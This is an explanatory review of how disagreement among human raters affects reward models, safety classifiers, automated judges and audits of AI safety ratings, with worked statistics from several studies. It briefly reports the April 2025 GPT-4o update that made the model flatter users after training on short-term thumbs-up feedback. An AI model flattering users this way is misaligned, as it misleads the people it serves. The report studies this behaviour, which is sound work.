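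For a model to learn a taste, the taste must also follow a pattern that the model can recognise. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open reward model trained on Anthropic's dataset. After training, the model still gave a higher score to the reply that raters had rejected in 26% of the pairs. On 8% of pairs, it had agreed with the human label before this training but disagreed afterwards.

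The researchers compared the labels with GPT-4 Turbo's judgements. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times. The reward model seems to have treated many labels as exceptions to a general pattern. Revel and colleagues find that ambiguous pairs are partly responsible. Some of the labels that the reward model contradicted may have been careless clicks, and others sincere but unusual views. The dataset has only one label per pair, so there is no way to tell which. The two AI models might also share a bias that the human raters lacked.

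### Training on one group's ratings

Developers could also train separate models on different groups' ratings and see whether those models behave differently. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses that an open model without safety training had written to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses from 1 to 5 for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, and each response received about three sets of ratings.

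Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals and 44% higher for Black than for White participants. These are differences in odds, which can correspond to much smaller differences in ratings, though the paper describes some of them as percentage differences in the ratings themselves. People within each group also disagreed a lot, with Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44.

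The researchers then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each group. They used direct preference optimization, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model itself and needs no separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored their outputs from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046.

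These differences are statistically significant, so a group's ratings can affect a model's behavior. They are small compared with the 0.242 reduction in toxicity from training on everyone's toxicity ratings. They are also based on GPT-4o-mini's scores for emotional awareness, which may not match either group's judgment. Black users might find a model trained on Black participants' ratings more emotionally aware even though GPT-4o-mini gave it a lower score. To find out, the researchers would have to ask people from each group to rate the trained models.

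In *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024), 1,000 crowdworkers each read 20 pairs of similar comments about different social groups and judged whether it would be unfair to delete one comment but keep the other. Classifiers trained on different groups' answers behaved differently, but those trained on a group's own answers usually predicted that group no better than the others did. The answers of people aged 38 and over were easier to predict, whichever group had supplied the training data.

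One explanation is that individual variation outweighs the small differences between groups, and that some groups answer more consistently than others. If so, developers might gain little from training a separate model for each group. Lerner and colleagues had more success by training a classifier for each group and combining the predictions with equal weight. The combined classifiers predicted the answers of people who belonged to several of the groups better than a single classifier trained on all the answers did. The improvement may come from keeping the largest groups from dominating.

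### Keeping every rating

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity.

| Method | What the model trained on | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every rater's answer, separately | −0.242 |
| Average | The mean rating, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
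| Random choice | One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only responses that all raters scored the same | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did (0.242/0.158 = 1.53). The paper concludes that disagreement contains useful information about safety and that inclusive training makes models safer, but these claims are stronger than its results support.

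The result for averaged ratings is the main problem for the paper's interpretation. Averaging erases disagreement, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 become a 3, just like three ratings of 3. Yet it worked about as well as keeping every rating, with no reliable difference between the two. Both methods use everyone's answer. Majority voting discards a lot of information when about three people use a five-point scale, because all three may choose different points. The winner is then random, which may be why majority voting did hardly better than picking one rater.

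The methods also produced different amounts of training data. Keeping all ratings gave the models 5,475 examples, about three times as many as the 1,761 from majority voting. Full consensus probably left only around 260, because raters disagreed on about 85% of responses. A fairer test would give every method the same number of examples. It could also compare the real ratings with a version that replaces each response's individual ratings with their average.

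The rating scale had a similar effect. When the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to yes or no and dropped the neutral answers, toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242. This also fits the simpler explanation that models learn more when developers keep more of what raters tell them. The study gives developers a good reason not to reduce a few detailed ratings to a majority verdict, but it doesn't show that models benefit from disagreement itself.

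### A shared taste in a deployed model

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flattering shows how ratings can change a model, though users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were not the only possible cause. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI reports that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but does not estimate how much each contributed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. It adds that a single default personality can't suit every preference among 500 million weekly users.

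One rater's quirks are unlikely to explain the flattery, because one person's fondness for a certain phrase would hardly affect the total among so many users. But if most people are slightly more likely to give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them, collecting more ratings would not have removed that bias, only measured it more precisely.

The expert testers who had doubts before the launch did not name flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company later said it was wrong to launch despite their doubts. In this case, the judgement of a few people should have influenced the model but did not.

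Neither OpenAI's accounts nor the experiments above trace a deployed model's behaviour to the personal tastes of a few raters. Such an influence is plausible, since about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the comparisons that Anthropic reviewed in its early work. A developer that records who gave each answer could check by retraining the reward model twice, once without one prolific rater's comparisons and once without the same number of comparisons chosen at random. If the bonus for mentioning that a reply comes from an AI disappeared only in the first case, that rater's taste had influenced the reward model. Comparing language models trained with and without the bonus would show whether that taste also affected the replies users receive.

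## Tests of whether rater disagreement can serve as a reference

Developers test a safety classifier or an automated judge by comparing it with a reference, which is a set of human ratings. Usually the reference is a single label for each item, such as the majority verdict. But when 60% of raters call a reply unsafe and 40% call it safe, the developer could keep both shares, known as the label distribution, and measure how well the classifier predicts them. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) argue in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that subjective judgements have no single right answer and that the ground truth is a distribution.

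A distribution of ratings must meet two requirements to work as a reference. First, a new panel of similar raters must produce roughly the same shares of unsafe ratings, or a classifier could pass with one panel and fail with the next. Second, those shares must carry information about the reply's safety. If two panels of a thousand raters decided by tossing coins, about half of each panel would rate any reply unsafe, so the shares would be stable but unrelated to safety.

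### Scoring a classifier when raters split

Suppose a classifier calls the 60–40 reply unsafe, as 60% of raters did. If we score it against the majority, it is right. If we score it against the distribution, it is off by 40 percentage points, because its answer amounts to predicting that 100% of raters would call the reply unsafe. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* recommends scoring the classifier against each rater separately and averaging the results, which gives it 60%.

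The paper objects to majority verdicts because they overstate how well a classifier agrees with people. If 60% of raters find each reply in a test set unsafe and the classifier labels them all unsafe, it agrees with a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time, with the majority of five raters 68% of the time, and with the majority of 25 raters 85% of the time. With a large enough panel the score approaches 100%, although 40% of people still disagree with each verdict. Majority verdicts also treat all mistakes alike, so missing a reply that 90% of people find unsafe counts no more than missing one that 60% do.

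A classifier that can only output yes or no still does best by matching the majority. If it can output a probability, the developer can score it with the same logarithmic loss used to train reward models. On this reply, that loss is lowest when the classifier outputs 60%.

### Reliable shares from unreliable raters

A big panel can produce a stable distribution even when its members are inconsistent. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, measured this by twice collecting 13 ratings of how similar the words in each of 353 pairs are. Single ratings from the two rounds had a reliability of 0.574, but the averages of 13 ratings had a reliability of 0.940. When each person rates an item once, the formula for the reliability of an average simplifies to one named after Spearman and Brown, which predicts the gain:

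reliability of k raters = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the reliability of one rater. For 13 raters it gives 0.946.

The best evidence on chatbot safety ratings comes from *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024). The paper randomly split 112 of the DICES-350 raters into two halves and compared the share of each half that called each conversation unsafe. The shares correlated at 0.95. By the Spearman-Brown formula, two individual raters would correlate at only about 0.25. So even when individual raters agree very little, 56 of them can produce a distribution of ratings that another 56 would closely reproduce.

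However, both halves came from the same recruitment drive and answered the same questions. Recruiting a panel months later is a harder test, which *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) applied to several kinds of labels. In one set of tasks, 15 people judged which concepts were relevant to a news video, and the researchers repeated each task twice, at least three months apart. People within a round agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 to 0.44, but the share who picked each concept correlated at 0.85 or more between rounds. Some people may have taken part in more than one round, which would make the rounds look more alike.

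The shares were not consistent across rater pools when people labelled the emotions in short videos of faces. Scores from Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur, Budapest and an international pool correlated poorly. Inel and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of the raters, but each pool had only two raters per video. Single-rater reliability was about 0.25 in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur. At that reliability, scores from two pairs of raters in the same city would correlate at only 0.40.

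The two rounds of Google's 990-conversation study should allow a direct test for safety ratings. Aroyo and colleagues compare the returning raters' own answers across the rounds, but they don't compare each conversation's distribution of ratings between rounds. The public data would allow that comparison, since TensorFlow's catalogue entry for the dataset lists fields for the conversation, the rater and the phase of collection.

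The comparison would need to exclude returning raters, and some differences would still arise by chance. For a conversation that 60% of the population finds unsafe, two panels of 40 new raters each would differ by about 9 percentage points on average. Larger differences would suggest that the mix of raters, their instructions or their views had changed.

### What five raters can show

The table compares how the usual panels of three to five raters and larger panels would judge a reply that 60% of a population would call unsafe, assuming each panel is drawn at random from that population.

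| Raters | Chance of a "safe" majority | Standard error of the unsafe share | Apparent error of a perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 28 points | 23 points |
| 5 | 32% | 22 points | 17 points |
| 11 | 25% | 15 points | 12 points |
| 40 | 7% | 8 points | 6 points |

Five raters would return the wrong majority about a third of the time. (With 40 raters there is also a 6% chance of a tie.) The last column matters more to anyone who wants to use the distribution. The share among five raters can only be a multiple of 20%, and it usually isn't 60%, so a perfect classifier, which predicts exactly 60%, would look 17 points wrong on average.

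A worse classifier that predicts 80% would appear to be off by 23 points. The true difference between the two classifiers is 20 points, but the five-rater reference shrinks it to 6. With 40 raters, the apparent errors are 6 and 20 points, which preserves 14 points of the difference. Adding more replies with five raters each would measure the 6-point gap more precisely but would not widen it.

### More raters or more items

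Developers have to decide whether to spend their ratings budget on more items or on more raters per item. Pandita and colleagues summarise their earlier simulations on five datasets, in which adding raters improved the reliability of model comparisons more than adding items did. A total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was often enough, as long as each item had more than ten. Homan, Korn and colleagues likewise found that five to ten ratings per item are too few for many measures, and that collecting as many as 100 can be worthwhile.

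Those simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In their 2026 study, which also tracked raters' habits across items, Pandita and colleagues looked for the fewest ratings needed to reliably tell a good model from one with some of its answers scrambled. They used DICES-350 and Toxicity, a set of social media comments that people rated in batches of 20, with five raters per comment.

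| Measure | Toxicity, 30% scrambled: raters ignored | Toxicity: raters tracked | DICES-350, 20% scrambled: raters ignored | DICES-350: raters tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the most common label | 500 | 2,500 | 25,000 | not reached at 50,000 |
| F1 score (balances misses and false alarms) | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Average error in the predicted shares | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

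Tracking raters increased the number of ratings needed for accuracy on Toxicity about fivefold. The researchers tested only 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 ratings, so the true increase could be anywhere between twofold and tenfold. Part of the increase may also come from the method, which draws 20 comments with replacement from each batch of 20 and therefore often picks the same comment more than once.

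On Toxicity, some measures did best with a single rating per comment, which seems to contradict the advice to use many raters. To find out why, Pandita and colleagues cut DICES-350 to five raters and reran the simulations. The results resembled those for Toxicity, and the researchers suggest that having few raters may explain both.

A simulation that draws 100 ratings from five people only repeats those five people's ratings. If four of them happened to call a comment safe, the simulation uses 80% as the true share and leaves out how that share might differ with five other raters. A developer therefore can't use a five-rater dataset to prove that five raters are enough.

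*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about rating budgets. It reports that, for the same number of ratings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. The data had only three ratings per item, so the study could not test large panels.

The two results are compatible if the number of raters needed depends on the score. When the score is a plain average of ratings, one rating of a new item is at least as useful as a second rating of an old one. When the score depends on how raters split on each item, a small panel distorts every item's result, and adding items doesn't remove the distortion. Scoring against one rater at a time also avoids this problem, because even a single rating per item gives an unbiased estimate of how often people agree with the classifier.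 A developer who needs only that estimate can collect a few ratings on each of many items, but testing whether the classifier recognises disputed replies requires a large panel for each item.

The simulations also assume that the worse model's mistakes fall on items at random. Under that assumption, with 30% of answers scrambled, 100 raters and ten DICES conversations were enough to detect the difference in predicted shares. Real models tend to fail on particular kinds of request, and ten conversations could easily include none about medication, for example. A safety test needs enough items to cover the hazards, even when fewer would be enough to detect a difference.

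### How many raters is a classifier worth?

When people disagree, no classifier can agree with all of them, so a classifier's score is hard to judge without a human comparison. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* proposes rater equivalence, the smallest number of raters whose combined judgement does as well as the classifier.

To calculate a classifier's rater equivalence, a developer sets some raters aside and forms panels of one, two, three and more people from the rest. The developer combines each panel's answers into one prediction, then scores the panels' predictions and the classifier's against the answers of the raters set aside. Larger panels usually score higher, and the classifier's rater equivalence is the panel size at which they overtake it. In the paper's illustration, a classifier has a value of 1.96, so it predicts other people's answers almost as well as a panel of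 two raters does.

If the developer combines the answers with a poor rule, the panels look weak and the classifier looks strong. The paper therefore uses a rule that estimates, from the answers so far, how likely the next rater is to give each answer.

In a similar comparison in 2024, Movva and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the 350 DICES conversations as safe or unsafe. Its verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the share of raters who said "unsafe", compared with 0.51 for the median rater, and GPT-4 did better than about four in five individual raters. But the average of three random raters reached 0.72.

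These figures allow a rough estimate of how many human raters GPT-4 was equivalent to. A panel's correlation with the whole pool should be about the square root of the panel's reliability. With a single-rater reliability of 0.25, that gives 0.50 for one rater, 0.64 for two and 0.71 for three. The values for one and three are very close to what Movva and colleagues measured. GPT-4's correlation was 0.59, so it was equivalent to about one and a half raters. It was better than the typical human rater, but a developer who replaced a panel of three with GPT-4 would have followed the pool's view less closely.

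The result also depended on the prompt. GPT-4 reached 0.59 when it had to analyse the conversation before rating it, but only 0.47 when it rated it straight away. Three of the ten combinations of model and prompt tested beat the median rater.

### When human agreement is an easy standard

Developers often validate an automated judge by showing that it agrees with human raters as well as they agree with each other. How hard this test is to pass depends on who the raters are. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), a safety benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, compared an AI judge's choices with those of two psychologists, who stated which of two chatbots they preferred in synthetic conversations.

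| Pair | Agreement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge and first psychologist | 76% | 21 |
| AI judge and second psychologist | 60% | 15 |
| The two psychologists | 47% | 17 |

Chacón Sartori concludes that the judge met or exceeded the psychologists' 47% agreement with each other, which the paper calls the ceiling for the task. A judge that chose at random between the two options would be expected to pass as well, since it would match a psychologist 50% of the time. The 47% is also not a ceiling, because when two people agree on 47% of pairs, a judge can match both of them on those pairs and one of them on the rest, for an average of 73.5%.

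The judge's 76% agreement with one psychologist is better than chance, but its 60% agreement with the other could easily be luck. The paper describes the evidence as preliminary and leaves the validity of the judge's scores to a larger study. The two psychologists' 47% agreement with each other shows only that they had no detectable preference in common, and with 17 comparisons even that is uncertain.

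The same rate of exact agreement can mean something different on a longer scale. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), four experts rated how helpful 24 counselling sessions were. Two experts gave exactly the same score 47% of the time but were within one point of each other 97% of the time. The average of all four experts' scores had a reliability of 0.82, which makes it a useful reference.

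An automated judge can also meet the standard set by human agreement on the questions that matter least. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) found that clinicians agreed with each other more about safety than about which response they preferred overall, so the standard was higher for safety. The AI judge agreed with individual clinicians more than they agreed with each other on overall preference, but less on safety. On safety, it agreed much more with the clinicians' majority verdict than with individual clinicians, as one would expect if the majority hides individual differences.

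Matching the level of agreement between human raters is meaningful when those raters agree closely. For *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated emergency-care conversations and judged whether the chatbot had given in to the patient's pressure. Their kappa was 0.936, and a panel of three AI judges reached 0.957 with one physician and 0.936 with the other. But the panel was too generous on a second question, crediting chatbots with an appropriate refusal more often than either physician did.

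Agreement figures don't show which way a judge errs. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared AI judges with two clinicians who agreed on 74% of 50 responses (a kappa of 0.47). It reports that the judges tended to be more lenient than the clinicians, which made the tested models look safer. It also warns that several AI judges could agree with each other and all be wrong.

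### Whether the shares mean anything for safety

Much of the case for using a distribution of ratings is that it records how contested a reply is. A developer can then choose a different threshold for each product. In an app for teenagers, for example, it could block any reply that at least a quarter of raters find unsafe, whereas a majority label fixes the threshold at 50%. For questions of tone, politics or offence, the developer wants to know how people react, so a large and representative panel gives about as good a reference as there can be.

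The split between raters who call a reply safe and those who call it unsafe can exaggerate how many people hold a lasting view on either side. Repeat ratings show that many people change their answers, so if 40% of raters call a reply safe, some of that 40% would have called it unsafe on another day.

The wording of the questions also affects the shares, and a large panel doesn't reveal this effect. Movva and colleagues found 27 conversations that GPT-4 called safe and most raters called unsafe. In 17 of them, the user had asked for advice and the chatbot gave a harmless reply, such as recommending open and honest communication. They conclude that the raters were less tolerant of chatbots that give sensitive advice.

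But the questionnaire listed medical, legal, financial and relationship advice as a type of harmful content, and a single "yes" marked the whole conversation as unsafe. Some raters may have been reporting only that the reply contained relationship advice. Another panel given the same questionnaire would reproduce their answers.

In DICES-350, a safety expert labelled each conversation and five others checked the label. Aroyo and colleagues report that the expert label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. In 30%, or about 105 conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's was "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. Since ratings from two halves of the crowd correlate at 0.95, recruiting more raters from the same pool would not close this gap.

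The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may have spotted policy violations that ordinary users would consider harmless. Alternatively, they may have seen dangers that the crowd missed. The dataset includes the experts' reasons for some labels, which would help researchers choose between these explanations.

Some dangers don't depend on anyone's opinion. Suppose a chatbot recommends taking two medicines together, and one rater in 40 is a pharmacist who knows that the combination can be fatal. The true share of "unsafe" ratings is 2.5%, so a classifier scored against the distribution of ratings would do best by assigning the reply a 97.5% probability of being safe. Adding raters would make the estimate of that share more precise without correcting the error. A panel of five would have an 88% chance of including nobody who knows about the danger, and a panel of 40 would still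 have a 36% chance.

Majority voting is less accurate than a single rater when most people miss a hazard. If 30% of raters recognise it, a single rater is right 30% of the time, the majority of three 22% and the majority of five 16%. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* proves that no panel size guarantees the right score when there is an objective truth that nobody has checked and a mistake does the same harm however obvious it was. A three-person panel can rank two classifiers in the wrong order when a single rater would rank them correctly.

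The paper describes such cases as uncommon, partly because obvious mistakes usually do more damage than subtle ones. That may be true for a company's reputation, but a patient who takes the two medicines is harmed just as much if the danger was hard to spot. The patient is perhaps also more likely to be harmed, since most users will know no more than the other 39 raters did.

A developer could send every reply with even one "unsafe" vote to a specialist, but careless clicks would make this expensive. If raters click "unsafe" by mistake 2% of the time, a panel of 40 will flag 55% of safe replies at least once. Asking each objector for a short reason would help, because a reason such as "these two drugs interact" gives the specialist something to check. If the specialist confirms the danger, the reference for that reply should be "unsafe", even if 39 of the 40 raters called it safe.

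## How audits account for differences between raters

An auditor can examine a set of ratings or a model scored with them. When auditing ratings, the auditor checks whether raters follow the policy, how much they disagree, and whether they would repeat their answers. When auditing a model, the auditor checks how often it gives unsafe replies, and usually accepts the ratings without testing them.

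In *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, Yang, Smart and Theron (2023) describe audits of ratings at large technology firms, where auditors compare moderators' decisions with agreed policies. They warn that subjective judgement affects the auditors as well as the moderators. When an auditor overrules a moderator, the two may be applying different standards.

### Running a noise audit

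A noise audit measures how much people's judgements of the same cases vary. Wahid and colleagues suggest that cancer departments could regularly measure how differently their doctors outline the same tumours. They also advise people to record their judgements before discussing a case, because discussion can spread one person's error to the rest.

To audit safety ratings in this way, a developer could have 20 people separately score the same 100 replies for harm, then score 20 of the replies again some weeks later, for a total of 2,400 ratings. Suppose the true variances are those of the earlier invented example, with 15 for severity, 20 for preference and 25 for occasion variation. The repeated scores separate occasion variation from preference. The auditor estimates severity from the variance of the raters' averages, which is about 15.45. Severity contributes 15 of this, and preference and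 occasion variation contribute the other 0.45, which is their combined variance of 45 divided by the 100 replies in each average.

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the severity estimate has a standard error of about 5, compared with about 2 for each of the other two estimates. The audit has 400 repeated judgements but only 20 raters whose strictness it can compare, so adding raters would improve the audit more than adding repeats.

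A noise audit doesn't need correct answers, and for the same reason it can't detect a mistake that all the raters share. Wahid and colleagues give the formula

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

If raters average 60 on a reply that deserves an 80, the squared bias is 400, while variation in severity, preference and occasion adds only 60 in total.

Researchers also use the term for simpler checks. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, audited labels for the moral values expressed in texts. One of their two measures was entropy, which is highest when raters split evenly. Entropy can help an auditor find disputed items, but like other measures of agreement, it can't show why raters disagree.

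### How severity can distort a comparison

Suppose two models are equally safe. A strict rater flags 30% of either model's replies as unsafe, and a lenient rater flags 10%. The strict rater happens to supply 80% of the first model's ratings but only 20% of the second's. The unsafe rates are then

first model: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%

second model: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%.

The first model looks almost twice as dangerous. Rating more replies in the same proportions would make both figures more precise but would not narrow the gap between them. A developer could easily create this problem by rating each new model when it is ready, with whichever raters are available that month.

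The best way to prevent this imbalance is to mix the models' replies and assign them to raters at random. An auditor who discovers the imbalance later can average the two raters' rates for each model with equal weight, which gives 20% for both models. But this works only if both raters judged similar replies. If the strict rater also received the more dangerous prompts, the auditor has to separate the effect of the rater from the effect of the reply.

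### The many-facet Rasch model

Educational testing companies face the same problem when different examiners mark different essays. One solution is the many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to hate speech in the form

log( P(k) / P(k−1) ) = θ − δ − α − τₖ.

Here P(k) is the probability that a rater picks answer k, and P(k−1) is the probability of the next less hateful answer. θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme a comment must be before raters agree with the question, α is the rater's own threshold, and τₖ is the step up to answer k. For example, a question about genocide has a higher δ than one about disrespect. Sachdeva and Boudol call α "severity", although a rater with a high α flags fewer comments and would ordinarily be called lenient.

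With a single yes-or-no question, δ and τ are the same for everyone, so only the reply and the rater matter. If the replies are all alike, the strict rater's 30% corresponds to log-odds of −0.85 and the lenient rater's 10% to −2.20, a difference in α of 1.35. Once the analysis allows for this difference, the two models are rated equally safe. A rater halfway between the two on the log-odds scale would flag about 18% of either model's replies, slightly below the 20% average of the two raters' rates.

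The calculation requires some overlap in the replies that raters judge. If the strict rater saw only the first model and the lenient rater only the second, the rates would be 30% and 10%, and an auditor couldn't tell from the data whether the raters or the models differed. If both raters also judged the same 200 replies and flagged 60 and 20 of them, the difference on those replies could come only from the raters. The two raters can also be compared indirectly, through a third person who judged some of the same replies as each of them.

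Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, caution that collecting several ratings per reply is not enough. If three people judge all of one model's replies and three others judge all of another's, an auditor cannot tell whether one model scored worse because it is more dangerous or because its raters were stricter, even if the raters within each group agree closely.

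### What the correction has found

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied a version of the model to ratings that OpenAI had published with an early study of summarisation. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles on four qualities, each from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences. T5, which had trained on human-written summaries, had the highest average score of the language models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the human writers.

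There are good reasons to doubt this new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so every source should have had a similar mix of strict and lenient raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fit a separate Rasch model for each source, because they could not estimate one that compared the sources directly. Each model has its own zero point, and the paper doesn't explain what makes estimates from different models comparable. It presents the analysis as a proof of concept.

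The hate-speech study by Sachdeva and Boudol had much more data, with 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions. They used 70 comments with more than 200 ratings each to place nine language models on the scale derived from the human ratings. All nine models flagged hatefulness more readily than the median person. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less, with a correlation of 0.52 between capability and α.

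A single threshold per model did not fully describe these differences. When Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each pairing of a model and a question, 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. The models labelled comments hate speech more readily than expected from their overall thresholds, but were generally less likely to agree that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. They also flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and comments about gay people generally less readily. Correcting for overall severity would not remove any of these differences, because they are preferences about particular kinds of item.

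### Weighting raters by their estimated reliability

The Rasch correction shifts a rater's answers up or down. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) propose a method that also gives some raters' answers more weight than others'. It assumes every reply has a true quality level and estimates how often each rater gives each label to replies at each level. An algorithm starts from the majority votes, uses them to estimate these rates, uses the rates to re-estimate each reply's quality, and repeats until the estimates settle.

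Suppose that 10% of replies are unsafe. A strict rater flags 90% of unsafe replies and 20% of safe ones, while a lenient rater flags 60% and 2%. If only the strict rater flags a reply, the probability that it is unsafe is

(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.98) = 17%.

If only the lenient rater flags it, the probability is 29%. A majority vote would count both cases as ties. STABLEVAL averages these probabilities into the model's score. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, estimates the raters' habits in a similar way but then picks the most likely label.

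Bonagiri and colleagues tested the three methods on simulated ratings. The table shows the mean squared error of the models' scores, in thousandths.

| Simulated ratings | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters per reply | 4.78 | 3.59 | 5.71 |
| Nine raters per reply | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 40% of raters adversarial | 8.42 | 3.47 | 5.54 |

STABLEVAL helped when many raters were hostile, but it did worse than a plain majority vote when each reply had three raters, a common number in safety datasets. Dawid–Skene had the smallest error in every simulated setting. Bonagiri and colleagues respond that STABLEVAL is designed to produce rankings that stay the same when the raters change. But on that measure, STABLEVAL tied with Dawid–Skene at every number of raters they tested, and both beat majority voting by at most 0.005 on a scale where 1 means perfect stability.

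The results on real ratings were mixed. In MT-Bench, 65 people judged answers from six models and were unanimous on only 16.6% of them. Across subsets of these raters, a model's rank varied less with STABLEVAL (an average standard deviation of 0.197) than with majority voting (0.259). With all the raters included, both methods put the six models in the same order. STABLEVAL was less stable than majority voting on 39 medical summaries judged by only two people (0.587 against 0.503). Two further datasets compared just two systems each, and their order did not change under any method.

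STABLEVAL can also turn a clear split into near-certainty. Suppose ten raters are each right 80% of the time, and seven call a reply safe while three call it unsafe. If both verdicts were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the reply is safe are 4⁷ to 4³, or 256 to 1. The reply receives almost full credit even though 30% of the raters objected. This calculation is valid if the reply has one true label and the raters make independent mistakes, but neither condition holds when the three who objected share a view of the reply.

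### What annotation teams check

All these methods need data that teams often don't collect. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects, nine of them also as managers. Seven had calculated agreement between raters, and eight had checked a sample of the labels by eye, but very few had checked whether raters agreed with themselves. One interviewee seemed surprised by the idea and doubted that anyone had ever done it, while another called it "low-hanging fruit" for judging the quality of a rater's work.

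Several interviewees knew that raters can agree and still be wrong, but felt that outsiders would not accept their data without high agreement. This pressure can change what a team measures. One interviewee's team, which labelled gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, chose to label longer passages to raise agreement. A stereotype that a lawyer repeated five times in one exchange might then count only once, even though the repetition could influence a jury.

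Harvey and colleagues also cite research on managers who treated low agreement as proof of bad work and refused to pay large numbers of raters. If the instructions were ambiguous, this would punish careful raters without fixing the instructions. The interviews can't show how common any of these practices are at AI companies, because all ten people held research roles in North America and only two had worked on general-purpose machine learning. Most of the others worked in law or education.

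### What developers disclose and what official guidance asks for

Published safety reports rarely include agreement figures, so outside auditors have little evidence of how raters differ. OpenAI published such figures for its clinicians, but they don't show whether the clinicians would repeat their judgements or whether one was much stricter than the rest. To check for the distortion in the two-rater example, an auditor would need to know what share of each model's ratings came from each rater and how often each rater gave a verdict of "unsafe".

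The audit in *VoiceNet* (2026) shows that developers can disclose more. It checked AI-written labels for voice recordings. Raters chose a level before they saw the AI's label, so it couldn't sway them. Two raters chose the same level only 27.5% of the time. Agreement between a rater and the AI was 1.8 percentage points lower, with a margin from 10.2 points lower to 5.3 points higher. Because the developers published how often two raters agreed, readers can see that an AI could match that rate without being very accurate. The developers also released the individual judgements and the analysis script, and said that the audit was unfinished.

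Official guidance concentrates on sources of uncertainty other than differences between raters. NIST, the US standards institute, published its report AI 800-3 in February 2026. According to the accompanying announcement, *New Report*, evaluators should specify whether a score describes a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions or on the wider range of similar questions. They should also choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. NIST demonstrates one such statistical model on 22 language models and three benchmarks, separating differences between questions from a language model's inconsistency on the same question.

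Evaluators could add human raters to the same kind of statistical model, though the announcement doesn't mention them. Without a term for the rater, a strict rater's grades could look like inconsistency in the language model. In a separate publication about its ARIA pilot evaluation, NIST lists capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty among its remaining work.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends using the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model in a comparison. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), also recommends validating automated judges against human judgements on a representative sample, but doesn't specify how many people should judge that sample or how closely they should agree. The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do, and excludes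 red teaming and tests of how models tend to behave.

### Automated judges and fixed standards

An automated judge can grade every reply from every model, so no model gets a stricter grader than another. This removes the distortion that produced the 26% and 14% figures. An automated judge may also grade the same reply more consistently than a person does. But that consistency reduces only the variation from one occasion to the next, and the judge still has its own severity and preferences.

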